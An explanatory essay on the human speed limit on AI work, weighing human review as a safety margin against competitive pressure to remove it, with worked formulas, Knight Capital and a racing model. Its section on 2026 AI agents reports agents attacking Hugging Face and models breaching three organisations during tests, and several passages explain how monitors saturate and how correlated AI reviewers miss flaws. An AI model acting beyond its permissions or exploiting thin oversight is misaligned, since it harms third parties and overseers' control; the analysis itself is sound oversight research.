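# The human speed limit on AI work: safety margin or cost that competition removes

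## How waiting for people limits the speed of AI work

The human speed limit on AI work is the ceiling on how fast a process can run because some of its steps wait for a person. An AI system may write a software change in four minutes, but if an engineer has to read the change first, it can't go live until the engineer has done so. Some people see this delay as a safety margin, because it gives somebody time to see what the machine is about to do and refuse it. One proposal would confine AI systems to giving answers and leave people to approve and carry out every action. The essayist Gwern rejects this proposal in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, partly because systems that act for themselves are worth more money than systems that wait, so their users will outcompete everyone else. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo,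 Mengesha and colleagues (2026) expect the same pressure to push people out of AI research itself, and they think this could lead humanity to lose control of the technology. It is therefore possible to believe both that the wait protects people and that competition will remove it.

### Direction, review and the loop

People do two jobs in such a process, direction and review. Direction means setting goals and choosing between options, as when a manager asks for a faster checkout page and picks one of three designs. Review means checking an AI's output or proposed action before it takes effect, as when an engineer reads the code before release. Checking afterward can also be useful, but it doesn't delay the work.

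AI is taking over the two jobs at different rates. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's 2026 account of how its Claude models help build their successors, describes engineers who still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method, and it reports that Claude is far behind skilled people at choosing goals. Pistillo and colleagues add a category, authorization, which covers the decision to go ahead with steps where a mistake would be severe or hard to reverse, such as a costly training run or the release of a model. Authorization is a choice between options, so it falls under direction. But the person deciding usually relies on a review, and someone who approves a step without reading the review has done neither job.

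*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026), a theoretical paper on how much human effort AI-assisted work needs, divides that effort more finely, into specifying, decomposing, verifying and correcting. Specifying the result and breaking the task into pieces are parts of direction, verifying is review, and correcting is fixing the errors that review finds.

A second set of terms, which comes largely from the debate over autonomous weapons, describes the person's role while the machine acts. Human Rights Watch defined three kinds of weapon in 2012. An in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command, an on-the-loop weapon does both while an operator watches and can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon does both without human input. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a law-journal article on the US Department of Defense, applies the terms to automated processes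 generally, but uses "in the loop" more loosely to mean some degree of direct human involvement. The stricter sense is more useful for questions of speed. In that sense, a person in the loop approves each action, a person on the loop watches and can intervene, and no person is involved while an out-of-the-loop system acts.

Only the first of these positions makes the machine wait. A person on the loop doesn't slow the machine unless someone deliberately runs it slowly enough for that person to keep up, and otherwise the supervision may have little effect. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon with a person on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the weapon was in effect out of the loop. A person's position can also change within one job. Someone may give an AI agent its instructions, glance at its progress while it works, and then hold the result until they have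 read it.

### One job: the ten-hour example

Suppose a job used to take ten hours, and one of those hours was work only a person does, say half an hour setting the goal and half an hour checking the result. AI takes over the other nine hours.

Two quantities settle how much faster the job runs. The human share, h, is the fraction of the original working time taken by steps that only people do; here it is 0.1. The AI speed-up, s, is how many times faster the remaining steps run once AI does them. Write T for the original time. The human steps still take hT. The rest took (1 − h)T and now takes (1 − h)T/s. Dividing the old time by the new one, T cancels:

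overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

As s grows, (1 − h)/s shrinks towards zero, so the overall speedup cannot exceed 1/h. For the ten-hour job, the limit is tenfold.

| AI speed-up (s) | AI's part | Person's part | Whole job | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 hours | 1 hour | 10 hours | 1 |
| 10 | 54 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour 54 minutes | 5.3 |
| 100 | 5.4 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour 5 minutes | 9.2 |
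| 1,000 | 32 seconds | 1 hour | just over 1 hour | 9.9 |
| without limit | nothing | 1 hour | 1 hour | 10 |

Raising the AI's speedup from 10 times to 100 times saves 49 minutes, and the next tenfold improvement saves less than five. The person works as fast as before, but their share of the elapsed time rises from a tenth to 53 per cent at s = 10 and 92 per cent at s = 100. The removal gain, the factor by which the process would speed up if AI also took over the human hour, therefore keeps growing as AI improves.

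This is Amdahl's law, which began as an argument about computer hardware. *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, a 1967 conference paper by Gene Amdahl, defended the single fast processor against designs that linked many processors together. Amdahl observed that about 40 per cent of the instructions in production runs went on managing data, and that this work seemed to be sequential by nature. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve it but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. Extra processors could then raise throughput by at most five to seven times. Amdahl made the case in prose, but the formula gives much the same range, with a ceiling of five if a fifth of the work is sequential and between seven and eight if 13 per cent is.

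Gwern applies the law to high-frequency trading. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, the trading system can never run more than twice as fast as it does now. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), on AI-assisted chip design, gives an example in which AI accelerates a step that takes a fifth of the time. Making that step 20 times faster makes the whole job 1.235 times as fast, and even making it instantaneous would only raise that to 1.25. The other four-fifths includes all the remaining work, whether or not people do it. Anthropic applies the law to itself and names human code review as a new bottleneck.

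Pistillo and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figure that Claude sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time idle, waiting for human input. The ten-hour job would reach that proportion at s = 36, when the AI's nine hours of work would take a quarter of an hour. The comparison is loose, because the 80 per cent doesn't measure how much human work a task requires. A session can also sit idle while its user attends to another session or goes home.

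### Where the formula bends

The formula assumes that the steps of a job happen one after another. *Between Spark and Silicon* points out that in real work, elapsed time depends on which steps must follow others, on competition for shared resources, and on when people are free. If the person could do the whole hour of human work while the AI was running, the ten-hour job at s = 10 would take 60 minutes instead of 114. It could not take less unless a second person shared the hour.

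Waiting for a reviewer to become available usually delays work more than the review itself. If the half-hour check has to wait until the reviewer comes in the next morning, the job takes most of a day, whether s is 10 or 1,000. A faster AI may save no time if the slower one would already have finished before the review slot.

The formula also assumes that the human share stays fixed, and its result depends most on this assumption. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (John Gustafson, 1988) challenged this assumption for computers, using results from a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Three programs there had sequential shares of between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent. Amdahl's law allows speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200 for such shares, but Gustafson reported 1,016 to 1,021. He argued that users with a bigger computer enlarge the problem until it fills the time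 available, while the sequential parts, such as loading the program, do not grow with it. He therefore based the speed-up on how long a single processor would have needed for the larger problem.

The same approach works on the ten-hour job. If the person still works for one hour and an AI with s = 100 runs for the other nine, the AI does what used to be 900 hours of work. Including the human hour, ten hours now cover 901 hours of the old kind, a speed-up of about 90, so the ceiling of ten no longer applies.

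But this holds only if one hour of human attention is enough for 900 hours of work. That might be enough for giving direction, since a short instruction can start a long task. It is much less likely to be enough for review, because there is a hundred times as much to read. In Liang's model, checking grows in proportion to output. So does specifying, because in any given kind of task there is a constant fraction of decisions where the agent cannot guess what the person wants. Total human effort therefore grows in proportion to the size of the task, and better agents reduce only the effort per decision. In Liang's simulations, that effort falls from 0.84 units to 0.36 when a more capable, self-correcting agent replaces an ordinary one. Liang acknowledges that the simulations cannot show that the model is right, since the proportionality comes from its assumptions. Those assumptions could fail,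 Liang notes, if automated tests or formal proofs replaced reading, if one high-level instruction settled many small decisions, or if an agent learned during the task and had less and less to ask.

The human share, h, can also fall as AI becomes more reliable, and here Liang's arithmetic looks more favourable to AI than Liang's conclusion. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a hundred-step task without error only 36.6 per cent of the time, so a person has to check along the way. Keeping each stretch between checks at least 80 per cent reliable requires a check every 22 steps. Liang stresses that the number of checks still grows with the length of the task, which is true for any given agent. But an agent that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time needs a check only every 223 steps, about a tenth as many. If people do fewer checks as reliability improves,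 h falls and the limit on the speed of the work rises. Whether the lower h is safe depends on whether the reliability was measured correctly.

### Many jobs: 40 reviews and 400 items

Amdahl's law concerns how long one job takes. Most organisations run many jobs at once, so throughput, the number of items they finish in a week, matters more to them. If a team's reviewers have 40 hours a week between them and need one hour per item, they can review only 40 items a week, even if AI produces 400.

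Adding more AI agents does not speed up work that is waiting for a person's judgement. In *The Orchestration Tax is You*, the software engineer Addy Osmani compares the developer's judgement to a single lock that every agent must acquire before its work can go forward. Starting eight agents does not make the developer judge any faster, and it makes the queue longer.

With the reviewers' hours fixed, four things can happen to the surplus:

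- **Items wait.** The backlog grows by 360 a week, and after ten weeks it holds 90 weeks of reviewing. Forty items a week still come out.
- **Production slows.** The team lets the AI make only the 40 items it can check, and the machines stand idle the rest of the time.
- **Reviews shrink.** Forty hours spread over 400 items is six minutes each. Everything goes out, and every item carries a person's approval.
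- **Items skip review.** The reviewers give a full hour to 40 items and the other 360 go out without one. Perhaps another AI checks them, but then no person has.

Real teams will mix these approaches, for instance by giving the full hour to the 40 items that look riskiest. Hiring lets a team review more items, but it still has to choose among these approaches. Clearing 400 items takes ten full-time reviewers instead of one, and another tenfold rise in output would take a hundred.

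The machines keep to the reviewers' pace only if items wait for review or production slows. If reviews get shorter or items skip them, 400 items a week go out and human speed no longer limits the work. This is hard to see from outside when reviews are cut to six minutes, because a person is still formally in the loop. Six minutes may be plenty for some items, but for an item that needed the hour, the approval provides about as much oversight as the nominal supervision that Human Rights Watch refused to count.

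Waiting for human review slows AI agents only if their actions can't take effect until the review is done. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident in which AI monitors raise 5,000 flags at a company where people review about 50 a week. They allow that reviewers would probably speed up in an emergency, but at the usual rate the flags would take a hundred weeks to clear. The flagged actions have already happened, and the agents can keep acting in the meantime. The backlog therefore doesn't slow the agents, but it leaves the company not knowing what its systems have done.

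The limit therefore works as a safety margin only if organisations let items wait or slow production, and keep doing so while the backlog or the idle machines cost them money. Those who expect competition to remove the limit predict that organisations will shorten reviews or skip them. When AI produces more than people can check, which of these four responses do companies, armed forces and governments choose, and why?

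## The case for the limit as a safety margin

An organisation gives up output when it lets work wait for a reviewer or lets its machines stand idle. An early reason for accepting that loss comes from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) warned that people can lack effective control over a fast machine because they act slowly.

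### Wiener's argument and Samuel's reply

Wiener accepted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. But he saw no reason why they should do so before the machine finishes its task, so they might discover a flaw in its plan only after it had carried the plan out. He gave the example of a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react and brake.

An off switch helps only if the operator knows when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who can't stand up because they send back no sense of the body's position. Likewise, he wrote, when a machine handles its data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". A factory set to make as many bottles as possible could bankrupt its owner if he learned only after six months of unsalable stock that he should have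 stopped it. Finding the remedy takes time too. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns. Wiener noted that the boy might have drowned if he had had to search his master's library for the counter-spell.

Wiener concluded that if people start a machine that acts too fast and too irrevocably for them to interfere, they had better be quite sure that they have given it the purpose they really want. His example of a machine for fighting a nuclear war suggests how hard it is to be sure. Nobody could train it on real wars, so its designers would have to use war games. If the scoring in those games differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the nation.

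Wiener asked for people's understanding to grow in step with the machine's performance, but he did not propose slowing machines down. Supporters of the human speed limit go further, arguing that machines should be slowed when people's understanding can't keep up.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written the company's checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from infrequent malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to show are the programmer's, or are derived from them by rules the programmer wrote.

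Wiener had already rejected this view in his article. He pointed to checkers machines that, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the people who had programmed them. Samuel could fairly reply that such a machine still follows its author's rules. That answers the worry that machines might have wills of their own, but Wiener's argument about time doesn't depend on that worry. The bottle factory does exactly what its owner told it to do. The infrequent malfunction that Samuel set aside also becomes serious when a machine acts thousands of times an hour.

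Samuel kept to his view. In draft comments on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later concern with automation an "almost paranoid obsession" and judged his fears "largely unjustified", given how much good computers had done. Two decades of mostly beneficial computing supported this view, but the same comments suggest part of the reason computing had caused so little harm. Connecting computers to the physical world had proved harder than people expected in the early 1950s, and this had held back the automatic factory. A computer that needs a person to carry out its results can't act faster than that person, so the fast and irrevocable action Wiener feared was probably still rare.

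The argument has continued since then. *Toward Ethical AIED* (2022), a work on AI in education, says Wiener's warning has been largely disregarded, but notes that the computer scientist Stuart Russell has returned to it. It describes a widening gap between machines and people, as machines become faster and more accurate at particular tasks while human abilities stay much the same.

### Harm before anyone notices

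Wiener gave no figures, but three quantities are enough to state his worry exactly: the rate at which the machine acts, the probability that an action is harmful, and the detection delay, which is the time between a harmful action and a responsible person noticing it.

expected harmful actions before anyone notices = rate × error probability × detection delay

Suppose an AI system takes 1,000 actions an hour, one in 10,000 is harmful, and people take 24 hours to notice. On average, 2.4 harmful actions happen before anyone notices. At 100 times the rate, the average is 240, even though the system is just as reliable and people notice just as quickly.

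| Setting | Actions per hour | Error probability | Detection delay | Actions taken during the delay | Expected harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 24 hours | 24,000 | 2.4 |
| 100 times the rate | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 24 hours | 2,400,000 | 240 |
| 100 times the rate, faster detection | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 14.4 minutes | 24,000 | 2.4 |
| 100 times the rate, more reliable system | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 24 hours | 2,400,000 | 2.4 |
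| A person approves each action, one a minute | 60 | 1 in 10,000 | 24 hours | 1,440 | 0.14 |

The figure of 0.14 assumes that the reviewer catches no errors, so it comes entirely from the slower pace. If reviewers catch nine errors in ten, it falls to 0.014. Reviewing actions before they are taken therefore protects in two ways, by stopping some errors and by limiting how many actions can follow an error that gets through.

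The number of actions a system takes during the delay is also the maximum number of harmful actions a single fault can cause. The formula gives an average, but errors that share a cause can happen all at once. For example, a system might work perfectly on 9,999 days out of 10,000 and get everything wrong on the other day. At 1,000 actions an hour, it would average 2.4 harmful actions a day but take 24,000 on the bad day. At 100 times that rate, it would take 2.4 million on the bad day.

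A slower machine does less harm over a whole job, as well as less per day, if people can learn from its early errors and fix the cause. Suppose a job needs 2.4 million actions, one in 10,000 is harmful, and somebody notices the first harmful action a day after it happens. At 100,000 actions an hour, the job takes a day, so it is ending, with about 240 harmful actions, when the first is noticed. At 1,000 an hour, the job takes 100 days. The first harmful action comes after ten hours on average, and three or four have happened by the time somebody notices it. If people can then repair the fault, the total stays at three or four. If the errors are random and nobody can fix their cause, the slow job also reaches about 240, unless somebody uses the slower pace to check each action.

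Another objection is that automatic monitors could shorten the delay, which would let the machine run fast. How well this works depends on false alarms. At 100,000 actions an hour, the system in the example takes ten harmful actions an hour. A monitor that catches all ten but also flags one harmless action in a hundred raises about 1,000 false alarms. At a minute per alarm, that is nearly 17 hours of human work every hour. At 1,000 actions an hour, the same monitor raises about ten alarms an hour, which one person can easily check. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, examines several failures, including oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene. With a much better monitor that flags only one harmless action in 10,000, the fast system would raise about 20 alarms an hour, which one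 person could handle. Whether after-the-fact checking needs a human pace therefore depends on how good the monitors are.

The detection delay also varies with the kind of work. Reid and colleagues point out that in software, programs can verify the output and errors surface quickly. In law, a qualified practitioner has to assess the work. In long-range planning, nobody can check whether a plan was the best one, and early mistakes compound at every later step. A human pace gives the most protection in fields like these, where errors would otherwise stay hidden for a long time.

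### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a financial firm in New Jersey, suffered a single fault of this kind on 1 August 2012. The firm had put new code into the software that routed its orders to the stock market, and when trading opened the router began sending orders that nobody intended. It sent more than four million in the first 45 minutes, according to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches 12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*. Advisor.ca, a Canadian financial news site, reported the regulator's findings that the router traded more than 397 million shares and took on several billion dollars in unwanted positions, and that the firm lost more than $460 million. The losses pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Investors rescued it, and it later merged with another firm.

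On average, Knight sent nearly 1,500 orders a second and lost more than $10 million a minute. At that rate, stopping the router after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million, though the loss probably did not build up evenly.

If a person had approved each order, they would probably have noticed the fault after a handful. But no firm could trade at Knight's volume that way, and the regulator didn't ask it to. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2013) found that Knight lacked adequate safeguards to limit the risks of its market access and had not adequately reviewed how well its controls worked. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges under a rule that requires trading firms to have such safeguards, which can include an automatic cap on orders. The case is therefore strong evidence that harm grows with speed and delay, but weaker evidence that the safeguard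 has to be a person.

### AI agents in 2026

AI agents can now act on other organisations' systems as well as their operators'. Reid and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment backed by more than 30 countries. It found that failures by AI agents carry distinctive risks because people have fewer opportunities to intervene.

An incident that July shows how long detection can take. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an attack that had run from 11 to 13 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them. These dates come from OpenAI's technical report, published in August 2026, and Fortune's coverage that month.

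Hugging Face, the victim, knew about the attack at most five days after it began. OpenAI, the company responsible for the agents, took nine days from the start to connect the attack with them, though its staff may have noticed something unusual earlier. By then the attack had been over for a week. Nine days is nine times the delay in the worked example, and a check that worked within a day would have found the attack still in progress. OpenAI later paused some of its model training for two weeks.

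Anthropic's detection delay may have been longer. On 30 July, the company disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The earliest of those evaluations took place three to four months before the disclosure, so Anthropic took at most that long to detect the problem.

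These dates are good evidence that the people responsible for an agent can learn of its actions long after it has taken them. They don't prove that approval of each step would have prevented the breaches, because a reviewer might have approved a harmful step without recognising the harm.

### People who know, and institutions that keep up

The formula counts errors, but taking part in a process also lets people know what it is doing, even when it makes no errors. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) retells an episode that the American critic Lewis Mumford liked to cite, in which the automatic control of John Glenn's spacecraft began to malfunction and Glenn insisted on flying it by hand. He could do that because he was aboard and knew how to fly it. Someone who becomes involved only when the alarm sounds has to learn how the process works before they can take over.

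People in a process can also refuse to take part. In a 1964 article that Hong describes, Mumford argued that technology built for central control had always had one serious weakness, its dependence on people who might resist or disobey. He thought automation had removed that weakness and so made the technology more dangerous. On his account, a step that waits for a person protects the public from the people giving the orders as well as from faults in the machine. This protection would still matter if the system made no errors, because the system would also carry out bad orders.

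Similar reasoning applies to governments and other institutions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, considers what would have happened if the events of the century from 1925 to 2025 had taken place in ten years. In that scenario, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a quite different and far riskier course. This is a guess, but few people were in a better position to judge.

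If every process sped up equally, the same events would just happen sooner. According to the Forethought paper, the danger comes from unequal acceleration, because human thought, learning and conversation are hard to speed up and many institutions run on fixed schedules. The paper compares this to a century with the same technological progress but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Wiener had a similar concern in 1960. He expected trouble whenever two operators act together on very different time scales, whichever is faster, and he warned against assuming that it is always better to use new powers sooner.

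The paper expects AI advisers to help with decisions, perhaps significantly, but it still expects the speed of human brains and institutions to slow good decisions. It does not claim that faster progress would be worse overall. Its argument supports a slower pace for society as a whole more than it supports review at any particular firm. A firm that makes its agents wait for review makes fewer errors in its own work, but governments get more time only if most of the organisations driving the change also wait.

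### Unused time and the cost of waiting

A delay protects people only if somebody uses it, and Knight had time that it didn't use. On 1 August 2012, before the market opened and the first bad order went out, one of its internal systems sent 97 automatic emails to a group of staff, according to Advisor.ca. The emails mentioned the router and identified an error, but Knight did not act on them that day, possibly because it hadn't designed them as alerts. The detection delay therefore includes the time people take to understand a warning as well as the time the warning takes to arrive. Rubber-stamping, or approving output without checking it well enough to catch errors, wastes time in the same way, because the work still waits for approval.

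Waiting can also do harm, which the detection formula leaves out. According to the Forethought paper, faster research would bring medical advances that could greatly extend healthy life, so delay would harm patients. Suppose a new medicine would save 1,000 lives a month, and one more human check would take three months. The delay would then lead to 3,000 deaths. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the medicine has a flaw that the check would find and that would otherwise kill 100,000 people, the check saves 1,000 lives on average, and waiting is worse. If the chance is 5 per cent, the check saves 5,000 lives on average, and waiting is better. Quick detection would remove most of the case for waiting, because if doctors spotted the flaw after the first hundred patients and withdrew the medicine, far fewer people would die without the check.

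Waiting for human approval can be dangerous when a system is defending against an attack. If an intruder is copying 1,000 files an hour and a security system must wait two hours for permission to cut the connection, the intruder gets 2,000 more files. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically, for a similar reason. One response is to require a person's approval before a system starts something hard to undo, but to let it stop activity without asking. A wrong stop usually does less harm than a wrong start, because people can restart the work after reviewing it. This doesn't help when stopping is dangerous, as it would be for a system that keeps patients alive, or when the defensive action is a strike against someone else, which is hard to undo and may also be too urgent to wait for approval.

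## The case that competition will remove people from the process

An organisation that waits for a person's approval gives up more speed each time its AI improves. Gwern calls the resulting speed limit a crippling disadvantage for the trading firm whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision. As the AI improves, such a firm may eventually prefer a much faster or cheaper replacement, even one that is worse than the overseer in many respects.

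### How the removal gain grows

The ten-hour job shows how large the gain from removing a person can be. While a person does the human steps, the job takes hT + (1 − h)T/s. If AI takes over those steps as well, at the same speed-up s, the job takes T/s. Dividing the first time by the second gives the removal gain:

removal gain = h × s + (1 − h)

The human share, h, stays the same as the machines' speed, s, rises, so the gain rises linearly with s. In the ten-hour job, h is 0.1.

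| AI speed-up (s) | Job with the person | Job without the person | Time saved | Removal gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 hour 54 minutes | 1 hour | 54 minutes | 1.9 |
| 100 | 1 hour 5 minutes | 6 minutes | 59 minutes | 10.9 |
| 1,000 | just over 1 hour | 36 seconds | just under 1 hour | 100.9 |

At s = 100, the trading firm, with h at 0.5, would run 50.5 times faster without its overseer. So the human speed limit holds back the fastest machines most, and their owners gain most by removing it.

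The time saved hardly changes, though. Removing the person saves 54 minutes at s = 10 and just under an hour at s = 1,000. A firm with a single job can save an hour at most, and it may well think the check is worth that. The ratio matters to a firm that can fill the freed time with more jobs, or that loses business to whoever finishes first, and both are true of a trading firm.

The formula also assumes that AI does the human steps as quickly as the other steps. If AI did them only twice as fast as the person, they would still take half an hour, and the removal gain would stay below two however fast the other steps ran. Removing the person also doesn't help if the step is slow for some other reason, such as a laboratory test that takes a week.

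Replacing the person can be profitable even if the results are worse. At s = 100, the process without a person produces nearly 11 times as much, so it would produce slightly more useful results even if nine in ten were useless. The firm benefits only if it can tell at almost no cost which results to discard, and if the useless ones do no harm. Software with good automatic tests sometimes meets the first condition.

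Machines can already do some work of this kind without human help. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, where the rules prohibited human help. The competing systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in software and produced accepted patches for 68 per cent of those they found. They also discovered 18 real, previously unknown flaws, and the average cost was about $152 per task. The organisers could mark the answers because they knew where the planted flaws were, but a company checking its own software usually can't do this.

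Another reason Gwern expects people to leave the loop is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to study and which experiments to run learns more than one that has to take what a person gives it. An agent can also decline to act, so with enough data it should do at least as well as a tool that only answers questions. Stuart Armstrong's post *Tools want to become agents* adds that the best plan a tool could recommend may be to turn it into an agent. But Gwern's argument compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, while buyers have to choose between the ones on sale. An agent that does better on average may also make mistakes that are harder to stop.

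Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters or worry about many machines failing together may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but argues that the pressure will always be there. This claim is hard to refute because it fits both a firm that keeps its reviewers, which is resisting the pressure, and one that drops them, which has given in. The formula gives a testable prediction that human approval should disappear first where h × s is large and mistakes do little damage, and last where one of those conditions fails. Gwern's example of advanced chess, in which people play with the help of chess programs and contributed less as the programs improved, fits this prediction, since a lost game harms nobody.

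### When dropping review pays

Where mistakes are expensive, a firm has to weigh the gain against the harm. If it considers only its own interests, it will drop review when

private gain > added probability of an accident × damage × private share of harm

The private share of harm is the part of the damage that falls on the firm. Suppose dropping review would earn a firm $2 million but add a 1 per cent chance of an accident that does $1 billion of damage. The expected harm is $10 million. If the firm bears 10 per cent of the damage, its expected loss is $1 million, so it drops review and gains $1 million on average, while everyone else loses $9 million on average. The firm would keep its reviewers if it bore more than 20 per cent of the damage.

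The firm may be unable to pay that much. A firm worth $50 million can lose at most $50 million, whatever a court orders, and that is 5 per cent of the damage from this accident.

Faster AI raises the left side of the inequality, because the removal gain grows with s. A firm that keeps its reviewers today might therefore drop them when its next system arrives, even if it is no more careless than before. But speed can also raise the right side, because a faster machine does more harm before anyone notices an error. If gain and harm both grow tenfold, the firm's decision stays the same. The pressure to drop review grows over time only where the gain from speed grows faster than the harm to the firm, either because errors do little damage or because others bear it.

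Firms also have to estimate the added probability of an accident, and they can get it wrong. Knight Capital lacked adequate safeguards even though the losses fell on the firm itself. Gwern thinks no high-frequency trading firm could stay profitable with many people in its trading loops, so when something breaks, people struggle to find the problem before the losses mount.

A firm that replaces its reviewers with a second AI system may make this mistake in a way that is hard to see. Suppose the AI that writes its software introduces a flaw in 10 per cent of changes, and the AI that reviews the changes misses 10 per cent of flaws in tests. The firm multiplies the two rates and expects flaws to get through in 1 per cent of changes. Ghanem points out that this is correct only if the two systems fail independently. If both learned from the same code, the reviewer may miss the kinds of flaw that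 the writer tends to make. If it misses half of the writer's flaws, they get through in 5 per cent of changes.

Ghanem says that nobody has yet measured this effect across building, defending and testing together, though measurements on pairs of systems suggest it exists. Different models, mechanical code checkers and formal proofs can restore independence for the kinds of fault they cover. Ghanem would still have people decide what the software should do, be accountable for it, and stop it as a last resort. None of these roles requires a person to read each change before it goes live, so even this fairly cautious position would allow much of the review that now slows software development to disappear.

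### Two rivals

Competition makes the firm's choice worse. Suppose two firms share a fixed market, so the $2 million one gains by dropping review comes from the other. Each firm's accident risk is the same as before, and each bears 10 per cent of the damage from its own accidents. The table shows one firm's result in millions of dollars, compared with both firms keeping review.

| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
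|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps review | 0 | −2 |
| Firm drops review | +1 | −1 |

The firm is $1 million better off if it drops review, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both drop it. Neither wins customers from the other, and each has an expected loss of $1 million that they would have avoided if both had kept review. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The public's expected loss is $18 million.

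This result depends on each firm gaining at its rival's expense. If dropping review cut each firm's costs by $2 million instead, both would end up $1 million ahead, and the whole loss would fall on outsiders. The firms in the table would want an agreement to keep review if they could trust each other to honour it, but the cost-cutting firms would not, so somebody else would have to impose one. Most real markets probably mix the two cases, since faster work both lowers costs and takes customers from slower firms.

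### A race to be first

In the table, the firms take risks partly because other people bear most of the damage. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows that competitors may take large risks even when they would suffer the full harm of a disaster.

In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each of the n teams has a capability, c, a random number between 0 and μ. Each chooses a level of safety, z, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The paper calls this level s, but s already stands for the AI speed-up here. A team's score is c − z, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability z and otherwise causes a disaster.

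A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When the other important quantity, μ, is large, skill mostly decides who wins. When μ is small, a team can overtake a more skilful one by taking risks.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams choose the same z, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, two things happen:

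- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth z × e, because the AI works with probability z either way and the team values its own success by e more. The cut therefore gains it εze/μ.
- The team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the AI is now more dangerous by ε. This costs it ε/n.

Teams keep cutting safety until the gain and the cost are equal, which gives

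z = μ / (e × n)

or complete safety if μ is at least e × n. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and there is a 50 per cent chance of disaster.

The safety level teams choose depends on what they know about each other's capability. If each team knows only its own capability c, it chooses a safety level z of c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take more risk than strong ones. If everyone knows every team's capability, the leading team wins and only has to consider the runner-up. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level z, the runner-up could overtake only by cutting its safety to just below z − Δ. The runner-up prefers to let the leader win if z − Δ is no more than z(1 − e), so the leader can choose a safety level as high as Δ/e.

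The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Setting | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

These numbers show what makes the race more or less dangerous, but they aren't forecasts, since nobody has measured e or μ for real AI developers. The race is safer when enmity is lower or when it depends more on skill. Ignorance is the safest condition, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but if each team knows only its own capability, with e at 0.5 and μ at 6, the chance of disaster is about 2.1 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that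 case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are five.

The model has no term for machine speed, but the removal gain suggests how to add one. If a team can move ten times faster by skipping human review, skipping it may matter more than being skilful. Faster AI would then have the same effect as lowering μ, and every column of the table would get worse.

The result depends largely on enmity, e. At e = 0, teams choose complete safety if they know every team's capability or none, not even their own. At e = 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster. Few companies can believe that a competitor's success is as bad as a catastrophe that would hurt them too, though a government might come closer to believing it about an enemy state. Making companies pay for accidents would not help much in this kind of race, because the teams already bear the full harm of a disaster. Armstrong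 and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging teams.

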